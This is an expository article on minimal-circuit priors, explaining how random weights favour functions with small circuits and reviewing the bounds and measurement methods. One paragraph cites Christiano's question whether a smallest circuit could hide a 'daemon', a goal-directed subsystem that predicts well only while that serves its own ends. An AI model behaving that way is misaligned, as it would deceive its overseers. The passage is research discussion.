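# Minimal-circuit priors in neural network generalisation: what the term means and what evidence supports it

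## Circuits, functions and random weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the network generalises if its outputs are also right on inputs outside that set. Minimal-circuit priors are one proposed explanation of why networks generalise as often as they do. The proposal is that a network with randomly drawn weights is far more likely to compute a given function if a small logic circuit could also compute it, and that the patterns people want networks to learn tend to be functions of this kind.

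Such an explanation is needed because fitting the training examples does not guarantee that a network will classify new ones well. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues attached random labels to CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained ordinary image networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels in little more time than the true ones. Yet networks of this sort classify new photographs well when trained on the true labels. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) start from this contrast in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. A network that can fit any labels can also fit the true labels in countless useless ways, for example by getting every training photograph right and every other one wrong. Something other than the network's capacity must therefore favour the useful fits.

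### From weights to functions

Photographs are awkward to reason about, so much of the work on this question uses a toy case small enough to count, with seven input bits and one output bit. A function of this kind can be written as a truth table with 128 rows, one for each setting of the input bits. Each row holds a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 units each for this case. Each hidden unit is a "ReLU", which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network has 2,001 weights, including the constant offset of every unit. They checked that it can express almost all of the 2^128 functions.

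The *parameter-function map* takes a setting of the network's weights to the function the network computes with them. If θ is the full list of 2,001 numbers, the map sends θ to a truth table, f_θ. A great many settings give the same table, since slightly changing one weight usually leaves all 128 output bits unchanged.

The *sampling prior*, P(f), is the probability that a network computes f when θ is drawn at random, for example with each weight from a normal distribution with a stated standard deviation. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard et al., 2019) uses the same definition. P(f) depends on the architecture and the distribution over weights, but not on training.

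Training data come in by conditioning. Take as the target *parity*, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1, and suppose the training data D give its value on 64 of the 128 rows. The other 64 rows are free, so 2^64 functions fit the data perfectly, and exactly one of them is parity. The *posterior* is the sampling prior restricted to these survivors and rescaled to sum to one:

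P(f | D) = P(f) / P(D) if f agrees with D, and 0 otherwise,

where P(D) is the total prior probability of all the functions that agree with D. There is a crude way to sample from it, which is to draw random weights over and over until a network happens to fit the data. (Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce error, and how far it resembles such sampling is an empirical matter.)

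Under this formula, data rule out the functions that don't fit but leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If all 2^128 functions started out equally likely, half of the remaining functions would output 0 on any unseen row and half would output 1, so a network drawn from the posterior would do no better than chance on those rows. Any generalisation must therefore come from some functions having a higher prior probability P(f) than others.

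The prior must also be extremely uneven. For parity to hold most of the posterior, its prior probability must exceed that of the other 2^64 − 1 functions that fit the training data combined. Being a billion times likelier than each of them would not be enough. Good accuracy requires slightly less unevenness, because a function that differs from parity on two or three rows would do nearly as well, but the arithmetic is similar.

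### Boolean circuits and their size

A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free network of logic gates that computes a function from bits to bits. Each gate takes one or two bits and outputs a single bit. Common gates include AND, OR, NOT and XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The *circuit size* of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it using a given set of gates.

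If XOR is an allowed gate, parity on seven bits has size six. The first gate XORs the first two bits, and each of the other five XORs the previous result with the next bit. No function that depends on all seven bits can have a smaller circuit, because combining seven inputs into one output takes at least six two-input gates.

The size of the smallest circuit depends on which gates are allowed. Without XOR gates, each XOR can be built from four others, as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), so seven-bit parity needs at most 24 gates. The number rises much further if the circuit must also be shallow. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs of inputs and negated inputs, in effect a circuit two layers deep. Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, gives a short argument that parity needs many gates in this form. If one of the ANDs left out an input, flipping that input would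 change the parity but not the AND, and the formula would output 1 on a row where it should output 0. So every AND must include all seven bits and therefore covers only one row. Parity has 64 rows with output 1, so it needs 64 ANDs, or 447 two-input AND and OR operations before counting negations.

Few functions of many bits have a circuit as small as six gates. Claude Shannon proved the general result in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). As Beame and Sabharwal (2004) state it in their lecture notes on complexity theory, almost all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, up to lower-order terms. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1965 that about 2^n/n gates are also enough for every function, so nearly all functions need about as many gates as the hardest ones.

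The proof is a count, and it works for seven bits too. Allow all 16 possible two-input gates and build a circuit one gate at a time. The first gate takes its inputs from one of 21 pairs of input bits, which with 16 kinds of gate makes 336 options. The second can also use the output of the first, so it has 28 pairs and 448 options, and so on. Multiplying up to twelve gates gives about 2^120 circuits. That is a huge number, but there are 2^128 functions, so twelve gates or fewer can reach less than one percent of them. More than 99 percent of seven-bit functions need at least thirteen gates, against parity's six. (The formula 2^n/n gives about 18 for n = 7, though the theorem is about large n and one shouldn't lean on the exact figure.)

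This is why a random truth table is a poor stand-in for a real task. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained 10,000 small recurrent networks, whose connections may form loops, on Boolean functions drawn uniformly at random, and the functions proved hard for them. The paper explained this by Shannon's result that almost all such functions require very large circuits. That explanation may be incomplete, because most of the networks still failed to compute most functions exactly when the study drew functions with a more varied mix of complexity.

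Circuits and neural networks are close relatives. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that small feedforward networks, those whose signals run one way from input to output, can directly encode small binary circuits. Parity shows how cheap the encoding can be. Let s be the number of 1s in the input, and write r(z) for the output of a ReLU unit with input z. Then

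r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2) − 2r(s − 3) + 2r(s − 4) − 2r(s − 5) + 2r(s − 6)

equals 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. Seven hidden units suffice, and the network described above has eighty. So there is no doubt that it *can* compute parity. How often it does so with random weights is another matter, and a cheap encoding does not settle it.

### Where the phrase comes from

The term "minimal circuit", as a name for the prior of a neural network, is much less settled than the mathematics around it. In answer to the question *What are some open exposition problems in AI?* on the discussion forum LessWrong, one user asked for an explanation of the priors of neural networks, adding, "I think it's called 'minimal circuit' or something like that". The user wanted them compared with the Solomonoff and Levin priors, which are priors over computer programs, and tentatively defined the neural network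 prior as a probability distribution over "types of circuits" that gives the probability of each type when the parameters are sampled at random.

That definition is close to P(f). But the answer then suggests that training, as a first approximation, selects "the highest-prior circuit that scores perfectly on the training data", and compares this to conditioning a prior on data. Conditioning is a different operation, because it leaves probability spread over everything that fits the data, whereas selecting the highest-prior circuit returns only that circuit. Confusing the two is common and easy, because "minimal circuit" can refer to at least three things.

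One is the sampling prior itself, which contains no mention of gates. Whether it favours small circuits is something to find out.

Another is a *circuit-size prior*, a hand-written distribution in which a circuit's weight falls with its number of gates. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, discusses it in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), an essay on whether penalising computation would make learned systems safer. He points out that circuit size yields a proper probability distribution without adjustment, because the number of gates is already a kind of description length. This is right if the description length includes the bits that specify where each gate's inputs come from. Counting only one bit per gate would fail, because the number of circuits with n gates grows much faster than 2^n. With the counting scheme above, a six-gate circuit takes about 56 bits to specify, plus a few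 for the number of gates. Parity would then get a prior probability of at least roughly 2^−56, compared with 2^−128 under a uniform prior. A commenter on the essay objected that "the prior that matters most" is likelihood under the initialisation distribution (the distribution from which training draws its starting weights). The commenter's point is that real networks have this sampling prior, not a hand-written circuit prior.

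The last is a rule that picks the single smallest circuit that performs the task. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether such a circuit could contain a "daemon", his term for a goal-directed system inside a predictor that predicts well only while doing so serves its own ends. He suspected that the smallest circuit would be too small to contain one. He did not present this as a description of deep learning, and he thought the question had little importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures have a strong bias towards simplicity that a pure search for the smallest circuit lacks.

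A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose the target is parity again, but the 64 training rows are exactly those in which the seventh bit is 0. The smallest circuit that fits them computes the parity of the first six bits, using five gates. The smallest-circuit rule always returns this circuit, which is wrong on all 64 unseen rows because the seventh bit is 1 there and flips the answer. A circuit-size prior also favours the five-gate circuit, but true parity remains possible. A sixth gate adds about ten bits to a circuit's description, so any one six-gate circuit gets roughly a thousandth of the weight of any one five-gate circuit. Gate counts alone don't determine what the sampling prior favours, so one has to draw random weights and see which functions they produce.

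### Turning it into a testable claim

"Types of circuits" is also ambiguous, because many circuits compute the same function, and a "type" could mean either one particular circuit or the function. For example, 10,395 different six-gate XOR circuits compute the parity of seven inputs, one for each way of grouping the inputs into two-input XORs. There are also infinitely many larger circuits for parity, since one can always add two NOT gates in a row to any wire.

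For random logical formulas, both options make sense. Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues (2014), in *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions*, draw a formula at random from all AND/OR formulas of a given size and ask which function it computes. A function's probability is the share of formulas that compute it, which they calculate by treating those formulas as expansions of the function's smallest formulas. *Associative and commutative tree representations for Boolean functions* (2013) credits Kozik with an earlier result relating the order of magnitude of a function's probability to the size of its smallest formula. In this setting, adding the probabilities of all the wirings that compute each function turns a distribution over wirings into a distribution over functions.

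A neural network has real-valued weights and no logic gates to count. The seven-bit network performs the same 1,920 multiplications whatever its weights are, whether its output is constant or looks like noise, so it never becomes a smaller circuit. A distribution over wirings would need a rule for identifying gates from the weights, and the forum answer doesn't include one. The function can be read directly from the truth table, so it makes sense to assign probabilities to functions and treat circuit size as a property of each function.

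For a fixed architecture, distribution over weights and set of gates, the *minimal-circuit claim* is that P(f) tends to fall as the circuit size of f rises, and that this helps explain why trained networks are right on inputs they have not seen. The first part can be true without the second. Small-circuit functions might each be more likely than large-circuit ones but have less total probability, as in the case of parity and its 2^64 − 1 rivals, or gradient descent might not follow the prior closely enough for the prior to explain generalisation.

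The measure of size should not itself come from P(f). Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, define a target's complexity as the negative logarithm of the prior probability that a network fits it, which is a natural choice for proving theorems. But if complexity means improbability, "networks favour functions of low complexity" is true by definition. The claim is informative only if size is measured independently of the network, which is hard. Jukna warns that small circuits may use "deep, devious, and fiendishly clever ideas", so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

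Experimenters therefore fall back on substitutes, and a substitute can change the question. Valle Pérez and colleagues, for instance, measured "Boolean complexity" by having a program shrink each function to a small OR of ANDs and then counting the operations. Parity is very expensive on that measure and very cheap in XOR gates. A network bias that tracks the one need not track the other, and both may be standing in for something else, such as how often the output changes when one input bit flips. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as an open question whether deep learning minimises some notion of complexity at all and, if it does, whether the right notion is "Kolmogorov, circuit, weight norm, or something else". (Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.)

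Comparing parity with the AND of all seven bits helps to distinguish these. Both functions have circuit size six over two-input gates, but AND outputs 1 on a single row and is unchanged by most single-bit flips, while parity outputs 1 on half of the rows and changes with every flip. If random networks compute one of them vastly more often than the other, the sampling prior must depend on something besides circuit size over two-input gates.

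## Why redundancy in the weights favours small circuits

If every setting of the weights is equally likely, P(f) is the share of settings that compute f. Some functions get a much larger share than others because they leave most of the network unused, and the unused weights can take any values. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses this observation to derive a lower bound on P(f), and from that bound derives a guarantee about generalisation.

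Their simplest illustration uses bit strings instead of networks. Suppose a computer is given 1,000 random bits and reads them only up to the first end marker. A program that needs 50 bits, including the marker, leaves 950 bits free, so 2^950 strings run it and its probability is at least 2^−50. A program that needs 900 bits leaves only 100 free, so its guaranteed probability is only 2^−900. The short program is therefore far more probable, even though all strings are equally likely.

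Short programs have an advantage here only because the bits after the marker are free. If one draws uniformly from the strings that end exactly at their marker, each program has one string and short programs lose their advantage. Uniform randomness therefore favours simplicity only when more strings map to each simple program, or more weight settings to each simple function, than to each complex one.

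### Counting the weights that matter

For example, a network might have 20 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, and an output whose sign gives the class. It has 20,000 weights into the hidden layer and 1,000 out of it, and for the moment the neurons have no constant offsets. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so any one setting of the 21,000 weights has probability 3^−21,000, or about 2^−33,000.

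Now suppose that a network of the same kind with just 3 hidden neurons computes the target f. The usual name for the small network is the "teacher" and for the large one the "student", although the teacher does no teaching and only has to exist. The student computes f whenever three conditions hold:

- Three of its hidden neurons, say the first three, have the same input weights as the teacher's (3 × 20 = 60 weights).
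- Those neurons also have the teacher's output weights (3 weights).
- The other 997 neurons have output weights of zero (997 weights).

That fixes 1,060 weights. The other 19,940 feed neurons whose output the network multiplies by zero, so their values make no difference. Therefore

P(f) ≥ 3^−1,060 ≈ 2^−1,680.

This probability is tiny, but it is larger than it would be under a uniform distribution over functions. There are 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions of 20 bits, so a uniform distribution would give each a probability of 2^−1,048,576.

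The same count for a teacher with k neurons gives 20k + 1,000 fixed weights. Each extra teacher neuron fixes 20 more weights and lowers the bound by a factor of 3^20, about 3.5 billion. Random weights therefore favour small circuits in the sense that, if neurons are treated as gates, the guaranteed probability falls exponentially with the number of neurons the function needs.

The bound leaves out some settings. The teacher's three neurons could be anywhere in the hidden layer, and counting the roughly one billion placements raises the bound from 2^−1,680 to about 2^−1,650. Spare neurons could also stay active as long as they never flip the sign of the output, but these settings are harder to count.

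The theorem that Buzaglo and colleagues prove covers any depth and includes the offsets. Let the student have d_l neurons in layer l and the teacher d*_l, with d_0 inputs for both, and let each weight take one of Q values, including zero. For any activation function that maps zero to zero,

−log P(f) ≤ [ Σ_l (d*_l · d_{l−1} + d*_l) ] · log Q.

In the example, the hidden layer contributes 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 fixed weights and the output layer contributes 1 × 1,000 + 1 = 1,001, for a total of 1,064 out of 22,001. This agrees with the count above except for four extra weights, which are the offsets of the three teacher neurons and the output.

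With one hidden layer, the bound depends only mildly on the student's width. An extra hidden neuron adds 21 weights (ignoring offsets), and only its output weight has to be zero. Width matters more in deeper students, because every weight from a spare neuron to a teacher neuron in the next layer must be zero. With two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and a teacher 30 neurons wide, the formula gives 31,661 fixed weights out of about a million. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this number by giving each neuron an adjustable scale factor, much as common normalisation methods do. Setting one scale factor to zero then switches off a whole neuron, and the count drops to 5,532. Scaling doesn't help in the one-hidden-layer example, where their formula gives 2,065 instead of 1,064.

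### From probability to training examples

*Guess and check* is the crude way to sample from the posterior, drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. How many training examples does it need before that network is likely to be correct on inputs outside the training data?

Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Draw N examples independently and label them with the target f. The data never rule out f itself, so the functions that still fit have a total prior probability of at least P(f). A bad function, on the other hand, survives one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and all N with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). All the bad functions together start with a prior probability of at most 1, so on average no more than e^(−εN) of it survives. Dividing the one by the other gives

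average posterior probability of the bad functions ≤ e^(−εN) / P(f).

This becomes small once εN exceeds −ln P(f) by a little. The number of weights in the network appears nowhere except through P(f).

This works even if the target's rivals hold almost all of the posterior, provided that almost all of them are nearly right. Recovering parity exactly required the target to outweigh all its rivals combined.

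Buzaglo and colleagues reach almost the same result by following guess and check draw by draw. It would hit on f itself after about 1/P(f) draws, and would have to stop there. So it returns one of roughly 1/P(f) candidates, all drawn without looking at the data, and by a standard theorem the number of examples needed to choose safely from a list grows with the logarithm of the list's length. In their form, the returned network has error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

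N > [ −ln P(f) + 3 ln(2/δ) ] / ε,

for δ below 1/5 and P(f) below 1/2. The probability covers both the choice of training set and the random draw of the network.

For the 1,000-neuron student, −ln P(f) is at most 1,060 × ln 3, or about 1,165. Reaching an error below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence then takes (1,165 + 11)/0.1, or about 11,800 examples, which is about 1 percent of the possible inputs. The classical bound, which counts all 21,000 weights, gives 231,000 examples. Someone who knew in advance to search only 3-neuron networks would need about 720 examples, so the student's width still increases the number needed.

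| Hidden neurons in student | Weights | Weights to fix | Examples needed, from P(f) | Examples needed, from weight count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,100 | 160 | 1,900 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1,060 | 11,800 | 231,000 |
| 10,000 | 210,000 | 10,060 | 111,000 | 2.3 million |
| 100,000 | 2.1 million | 100,060 | 1.1 million | 23 million |

In the last row even the better bound exceeds the number of possible inputs, 1,048,576, so it guarantees nothing useful.

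A weak guarantee need not mean poor learning, but width does make guess and check fail in at least one setting. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that are products of weight matrices, on the task of recovering a simple (low-rank) matrix from a few linear measurements. They proved that guess and check deteriorates as the network widens, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data, while gradient descent does well on the same problem. With two linear layers, guess and check fails because each entry of the product is a sum over hidden neurons. As the number of neurons grows, the entries behave like independent normal variables, so measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. Depth had the opposite effect in linear networks with normalised weights, where guess and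 check approached perfect generalisation as layers were added. The outcome at large width also depends on how the output is scaled, and Vaintrob and Hänni obtain a guarantee that holds at infinite width by cloning the teacher's neurons instead of switching off the spare ones.

The lemma also bears on the *volume hypothesis*, the claim that settings that generalise well fill most of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data. With 20,000 examples in the 1,000-neuron case, networks with an error of 10 percent or more make up less than 10^−60 of all the settings that fit, unless the training set is an unlucky draw, which has a similarly tiny probability. A training method that generalised badly would therefore have to strongly favour this tiny fraction. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when practical methods do so, and experiments address that question more directly. For example,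 Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

The LessWrong answer confused conditioning with the rule that returns the fitting function with the highest P(f). The guarantee for that rule is of the same order as the one for conditioning, so the confusion is harmless in this respect. But the rule has to rank functions rather than weight settings, because under a uniform distribution all weight settings are equally likely, and choosing the likeliest one gives no guidance.

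### Related bounds, and noisy labels

Guarantees of this kind belong to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They bound the average error of networks drawn from a posterior using the relative entropy between that posterior and the prior. For guess and check, this relative entropy is −ln P(D), where P(D) is the total prior probability of everything that fits the data. Since P(D) is at least P(f), a standard PAC-Bayes bound needs about as many examples as the lemma does. But it bounds only the average error, and the simplest way to extend it to nearly every individual draw multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/δ, while the lemma only adds a multiple of ln(2/δ).

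*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) had already given a PAC-Bayes bound in terms of P(D) that holds for most individual draws. The bound uses distributions over functions because redundancy in the weights allows two distributions over weights to be far apart yet produce almost identical distributions over functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives the intuition that if a function with high prior probability fits the data, we should expect its error on new data to be small. These bounds don't assume a teacher, but they require an estimate of P(D) for the network and dataset at hand. Buzaglo and colleagues instead bound the probability by counting weights, which requires them to assume a teacher.

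Real labels contain mistakes, and a network that fits those mistakes can't be computing the teacher's function. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, handled this case for networks whose weights and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. Such a network is a circuit of threshold gates. They showed that a circuit like this can memorise which labels are wrong using close to the information-theoretic minimum number of weights, which is about 0.47 per training example when 10 percent of labels are wrong. An XOR of that circuit with the teacher fits the whole noisy training set and replaces the teacher in the counting argument.

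They proved that a random network that fits every training label disagrees with the true target on about 10 percent of new inputs when the training set is large and 10 percent of its labels have been flipped independently at random. A separate theorem establishes the same error, in the limit, for the smallest network that fits every label, so the typical network does about as well as the minimal circuit. But both theorems require at least 16 layers, and the one for random networks also requires hidden layers whose width grows faster than N^(3/4).

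### The same argument for logical formulas

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, derived a parallel result without neurons. The random object is a large binary tree whose internal nodes are AND or OR with equal probability and whose leaves are randomly chosen inputs or negated inputs. The learner draws trees until one fits the data. Let L(f) be the number of gates in the smallest tree that computes f. (A tree can't use the output of a gate twice, so L(f) can be larger than the circuit size.) For n inputs and very large trees, Lefmann and Savický proved in 1997 that

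P(f) ≥ ¼ · (1/8n)^L(f).

Each gate adds log₂(8n) bits to the bound, which doesn't depend on the size of the random tree. This is as good as the bit-string example and better than the network bound, which weakens with every spare neuron. By the same argument as before, a function that fits the data turns up within about (8n)^L(f) draws, bad functions rarely fit the data, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to L(f) · ln n.

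Berchenko takes the example of a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels each and estimates the permitted complexity of the target to be on the order of 350,000 gates. That estimate uses base-10 logarithms, but the proof requires natural logarithms, which reduce it to 150,000. It also omits a constant that depends on the desired accuracy. For 90 percent accuracy, the bound allows about 12,000 gates, which is still a large formula.

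For these trees, P(f) also has an upper bound. Chauvin, Flajolet and colleagues (2003), in *And/Or trees revisited*, proved that P(f) is at most about exp(−c · L(f)/n²) for some constant c, so functions that need very large formulas must be rare. They also computed the probabilities for three inputs. Each of the two constant functions has probability 0.165, a single input 0.031, an AND of two inputs 0.010, and the XOR of all three, which takes nine gates, about 8 × 10^−8. A uniform distribution over the 256 functions would give that XOR a probability of 0.004, so random formulas make it almost 50,000 times rarer. Functions that need fewer gates aren't always more likely, since a constant needs one gate (x OR NOT x) and a single input needs none, but the constant is about five times as likely.

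### What the bound leaves open

The bound depends on the distribution of the weights, especially on how likely a weight is to be zero. If nine in ten weights are zero, silencing a spare neuron takes only 0.15 bits, and the 3-neuron target has a probability of at least 2^−424, even if none of the teacher's weights is zero. If weights can only be −1 or 1, no single weight can silence a neuron. Two spare neurons can still cancel each other if they have the same input weights and opposite output weights, but this fixes half of the pair's weights.

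With continuous weights, an exact match has probability zero, so Buzaglo and colleagues prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer that only requires the student's weights to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. This bound depends on how far the training points lie from the teacher's decision boundaries. For normally distributed inputs, they found that these distances are close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound is no better than the one for discrete weights.

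Random formulas are just as sensitive to how one draws them. In *And/Or trees*, Broutin and Mailler (2015) generalised the relation between probability and formula size to many tree shapes, but the relation fails for some. In random binary search trees, even the leaf nearest the root gets further from it as the tree grows, and in the limit only the two constant functions have any probability, which is a bias towards simplicity so extreme that it is useless for learning.

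The guarantee also assumes that the target has a narrow teacher, which limits the targets it covers. The 3-neuron teacher above, for example, depends on its 20 inputs only through three weighted sums. For real data nobody knows how small a teacher could be, because no network classifies such data without error. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore calculated how small a perfect teacher would have to be for their bound to account for the test error of ResNet50, a standard image network that gets about 25 percent of ImageNet test photographs wrong. The teacher could have only a twentieth of ResNet50's channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters. It is hard to check whether such a teacher exists, because training might fail to find it. If the best teacher is imperfect, a version of the lemma still applies, but the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

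Finally, a lower bound for simple functions doesn't show that complicated ones are rare. A function that needs 1,000 different neurons has at least 1,000! settings, one for each ordering of the neurons. Its guaranteed probability is therefore about 2^−25,000, far less than the 3-neuron target's 2^−1,680, but its true probability could be higher than either figure. For neural networks, the counting argument provides no upper bound like that of Chauvin and colleagues.

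The lower bound is also too weak to be useful for some functions, such as parity on seven bits. The seven-unit ReLU formula for parity fits into the network with two hidden layers of 40 units if each weight can be any whole number from −8 to 7. Applying the theorem then means fixing 138 of the 2,001 weights at four bits each, so P(parity) is at least 2^−552. A uniform distribution over all seven-bit functions would give parity a much higher probability, 2^−128. For a network this small, the only way to find out whether random weights produce parity more or less often than the uniform distribution does is to estimate P(parity) directly.

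## How the prior is measured

P(parity) can be estimated by drawing random weights many times and counting how often the network computes parity. This works well for common functions but fails for rare ones, and the methods that can estimate the probability of rarer functions introduce errors that are hard to check. Testing the minimal-circuit claim also requires a complexity score for each function, and which functions count as simple depends on the score used.

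### Counting truth tables

Direct sampling estimates P(f) for a given architecture and distribution over weights. For the seven-bit network, one draws all 2,001 weights from the distribution, runs the network on all 128 inputs, and records the truth table. After N such draws, the estimate of P(f) is the fraction that produced f. Valle Pérez and colleagues made 10^10 draws for one weight distribution and 10^7 for several others.

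In N samples, a function with probability p appears about Np times, give or take √(Np). If the expected count is 10,000, the estimate of p is accurate to about 1 percent. A function expected to appear only once has a 37 percent chance of never appearing.

When a rare function does appear in the sample, its estimated probability is far too high. Suppose someone draws 10^8 truth tables for seven-bit inputs uniformly at random, without using a network. There are 2^128 possible tables, so almost certainly no two draws match, and each table drawn gets an estimated probability of 10^−8. Its true probability is 2^−128, about 3 × 10^−39, so the estimate is more than 10^30 times too high. This is why Valle Pérez and colleagues' plots of probability against complexity omit functions that appeared only once.

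If a function never appears in N draws, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis (Mingard, 2025), gives an example with five input bits. The truth table that repeats 1001 eight times never appeared in 10^8 draws, although a single gate computes it (the output is 1 when the last two inputs agree). This absence is only weak evidence against the minimal-circuit claim, because random weights could still produce the function with a probability of up to 3 × 10^−8, more than a hundred times the 2.3 × 10^−10 that the uniform distribution gives each five-bit function.

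It is occasionally possible to calculate a probability that is too small to estimate by sampling. The thesis does this for four-bit parity in a small network whose first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1. Exactly 8! of the 3^32 settings of those weights compute parity, which gives a probability of 2 × 10^−11, or about one in 50 billion. Parity and 630 other four-bit functions did not appear in a sample of 10^8 draws.

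With seven input bits, even 10^10 draws cover only a small part of the distribution. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the r-th most common function in their sample had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. If all 2^128 functions follow this pattern, only the 110 million or so most probable ones should appear at least once in 10^10 draws. Together they hold about a fifth of the total probability, so any claim about the other four fifths is an extrapolation.

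In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) grouped functions by complexity score and estimated the total probability of each group. 10^8 draws are plenty for this when the group as a whole is common, even if each function in it is too rare to measure. The estimate doesn't show how the probability is spread within the group.

Direct sampling can also estimate the posterior, by drawing random weights and keeping the draws that fit the training set. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did this for the seven-bit network in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, using 10^10 draws and training sets of 32 rows. To get enough draws that fit, they had to choose targets that random weights already produced fairly often. The method is therefore most accurate on the targets for which the prior is most helpful.

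### Very wide networks

The Gaussian-process approximation estimates a function's probability without sampling networks until the function appears. The calculation uses a list of inputs, a label for each, the architecture and the variances of the weights. If the inputs are all 128 rows of the truth table, the result is an estimate of P(f). Nobody can list every possible photograph, so for photographs "function" means a labelling of a chosen set of images.

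The approximation relies on the fact that a network's output is a weighted sum over the units of its last hidden layer. When there are very many units with random weights, this sum follows a normal distribution, and the outputs on several inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. One can compute the covariance between the outputs on each pair of inputs from the architecture and the weight variances. The label is 1 when the output is positive, so the probability of a labelling is the probability that these correlated outputs have the matching pattern of signs.

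With two inputs there is an exact formula. If their outputs have correlation ρ, both labels are 1 with probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π.

For ρ = 0.9 this is 0.43, while the probability of a 1 on the first input and a 0 on the second is 0.07. Labellings that give similar inputs the same label are therefore more probable, and the effect compounds over many inputs.

With 128 inputs there is no general formula for the probability, so researchers usually use a second approximation called expectation propagation. It replaces each requirement of the form "this output must be positive" with a bell-shaped curve and adjusts the curves one at a time until they are consistent with one another. The product of the curves and the original distribution is easy to integrate, and the integral is the estimated probability.

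The first approximation, treating the network as infinitely wide, seems to cause little error in the cases that have been checked. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared samples from a network with two hidden layers of 784 units to samples from the matching Gaussian process, using ten images of handwritten digits, and the frequencies of the labellings agreed very well. This is an easy test, though, because ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings.

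Expectation propagation is the weaker step. Valle Pérez and colleagues thought it tended to overestimate probabilities. When Mingard and colleagues checked it against their 10^10 direct draws, they found its estimates were close for the simplest targets and far too low for more complex ones. For the most complex targets they tried, samples from the approximation never contained the same function twice. These targets were still simple compared with a typical truth table, so the error for typical functions could be larger.

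If the estimate is too low for complex functions and about right for simple ones, a plot of probability against complexity falls too steeply, and the network looks more biased towards simplicity than it is. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the method estimates relative probabilities reasonably well and absolute ones less well. They multiplied the estimates for each dataset by a constant to make them sum to one, but this can't correct an error that depends on the complexity of the function. The constant was 3.59 for a network trained on digits, 97 for one trained on radar data and 115,000 for a recurrent network trained on film reviews.

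Expectation propagation can be avoided by treating the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and fitting them with squared error, which allows the posterior to be sampled exactly. In the seven-bit tests, the results agreed reasonably well with direct sampling. However, like direct sampling, this method relies on counting samples, so it cannot measure functions with probability below about 1/N.

### The volume around one trained network

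Neither method is practical for a language model. An alternative is to start from a single trained network and estimate how likely random weights are to land near it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define "near" by behaviour. Their neighbourhood contains every point that can be reached by moving in a straight line from the trained weights before the network's predictions change too much. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new predicted probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs, and the usual limit is 0.01 nats. The neighbourhood's *local volume* is the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution fall inside it. Wang-Landau sampling, a method from physics, instead estimates the volume at each level of training error.

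Ordinary volume would often be infinite. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the predictions. Weighting by the initialisation distribution keeps the volume finite. Ordinary volume is easier to follow, but it has the same main difficulty.

Let n be the number of weights and r(u) the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood in direction u, which a binary search can find. Then

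volume = (A/n) × average of r(u)^n over all directions u,

where A is the surface area of the unit sphere in n dimensions. One picks k random directions, measures the distance in each and averages. This estimator is unbiased, but in practice almost every estimate is far too low.

To see why, suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 4,810 dimensions, with half of its axes of length 1 and the other half of length 10. Its true volume equals that of a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. But a random direction includes some movement along every axis, so the short axes limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.41. The typical estimate is too low by the ratio of these two radii raised to the power 4,810, which is a factor of about 10^1,690. The missing volume lies in very rare directions along the long axes, which no feasible number of samples would find.

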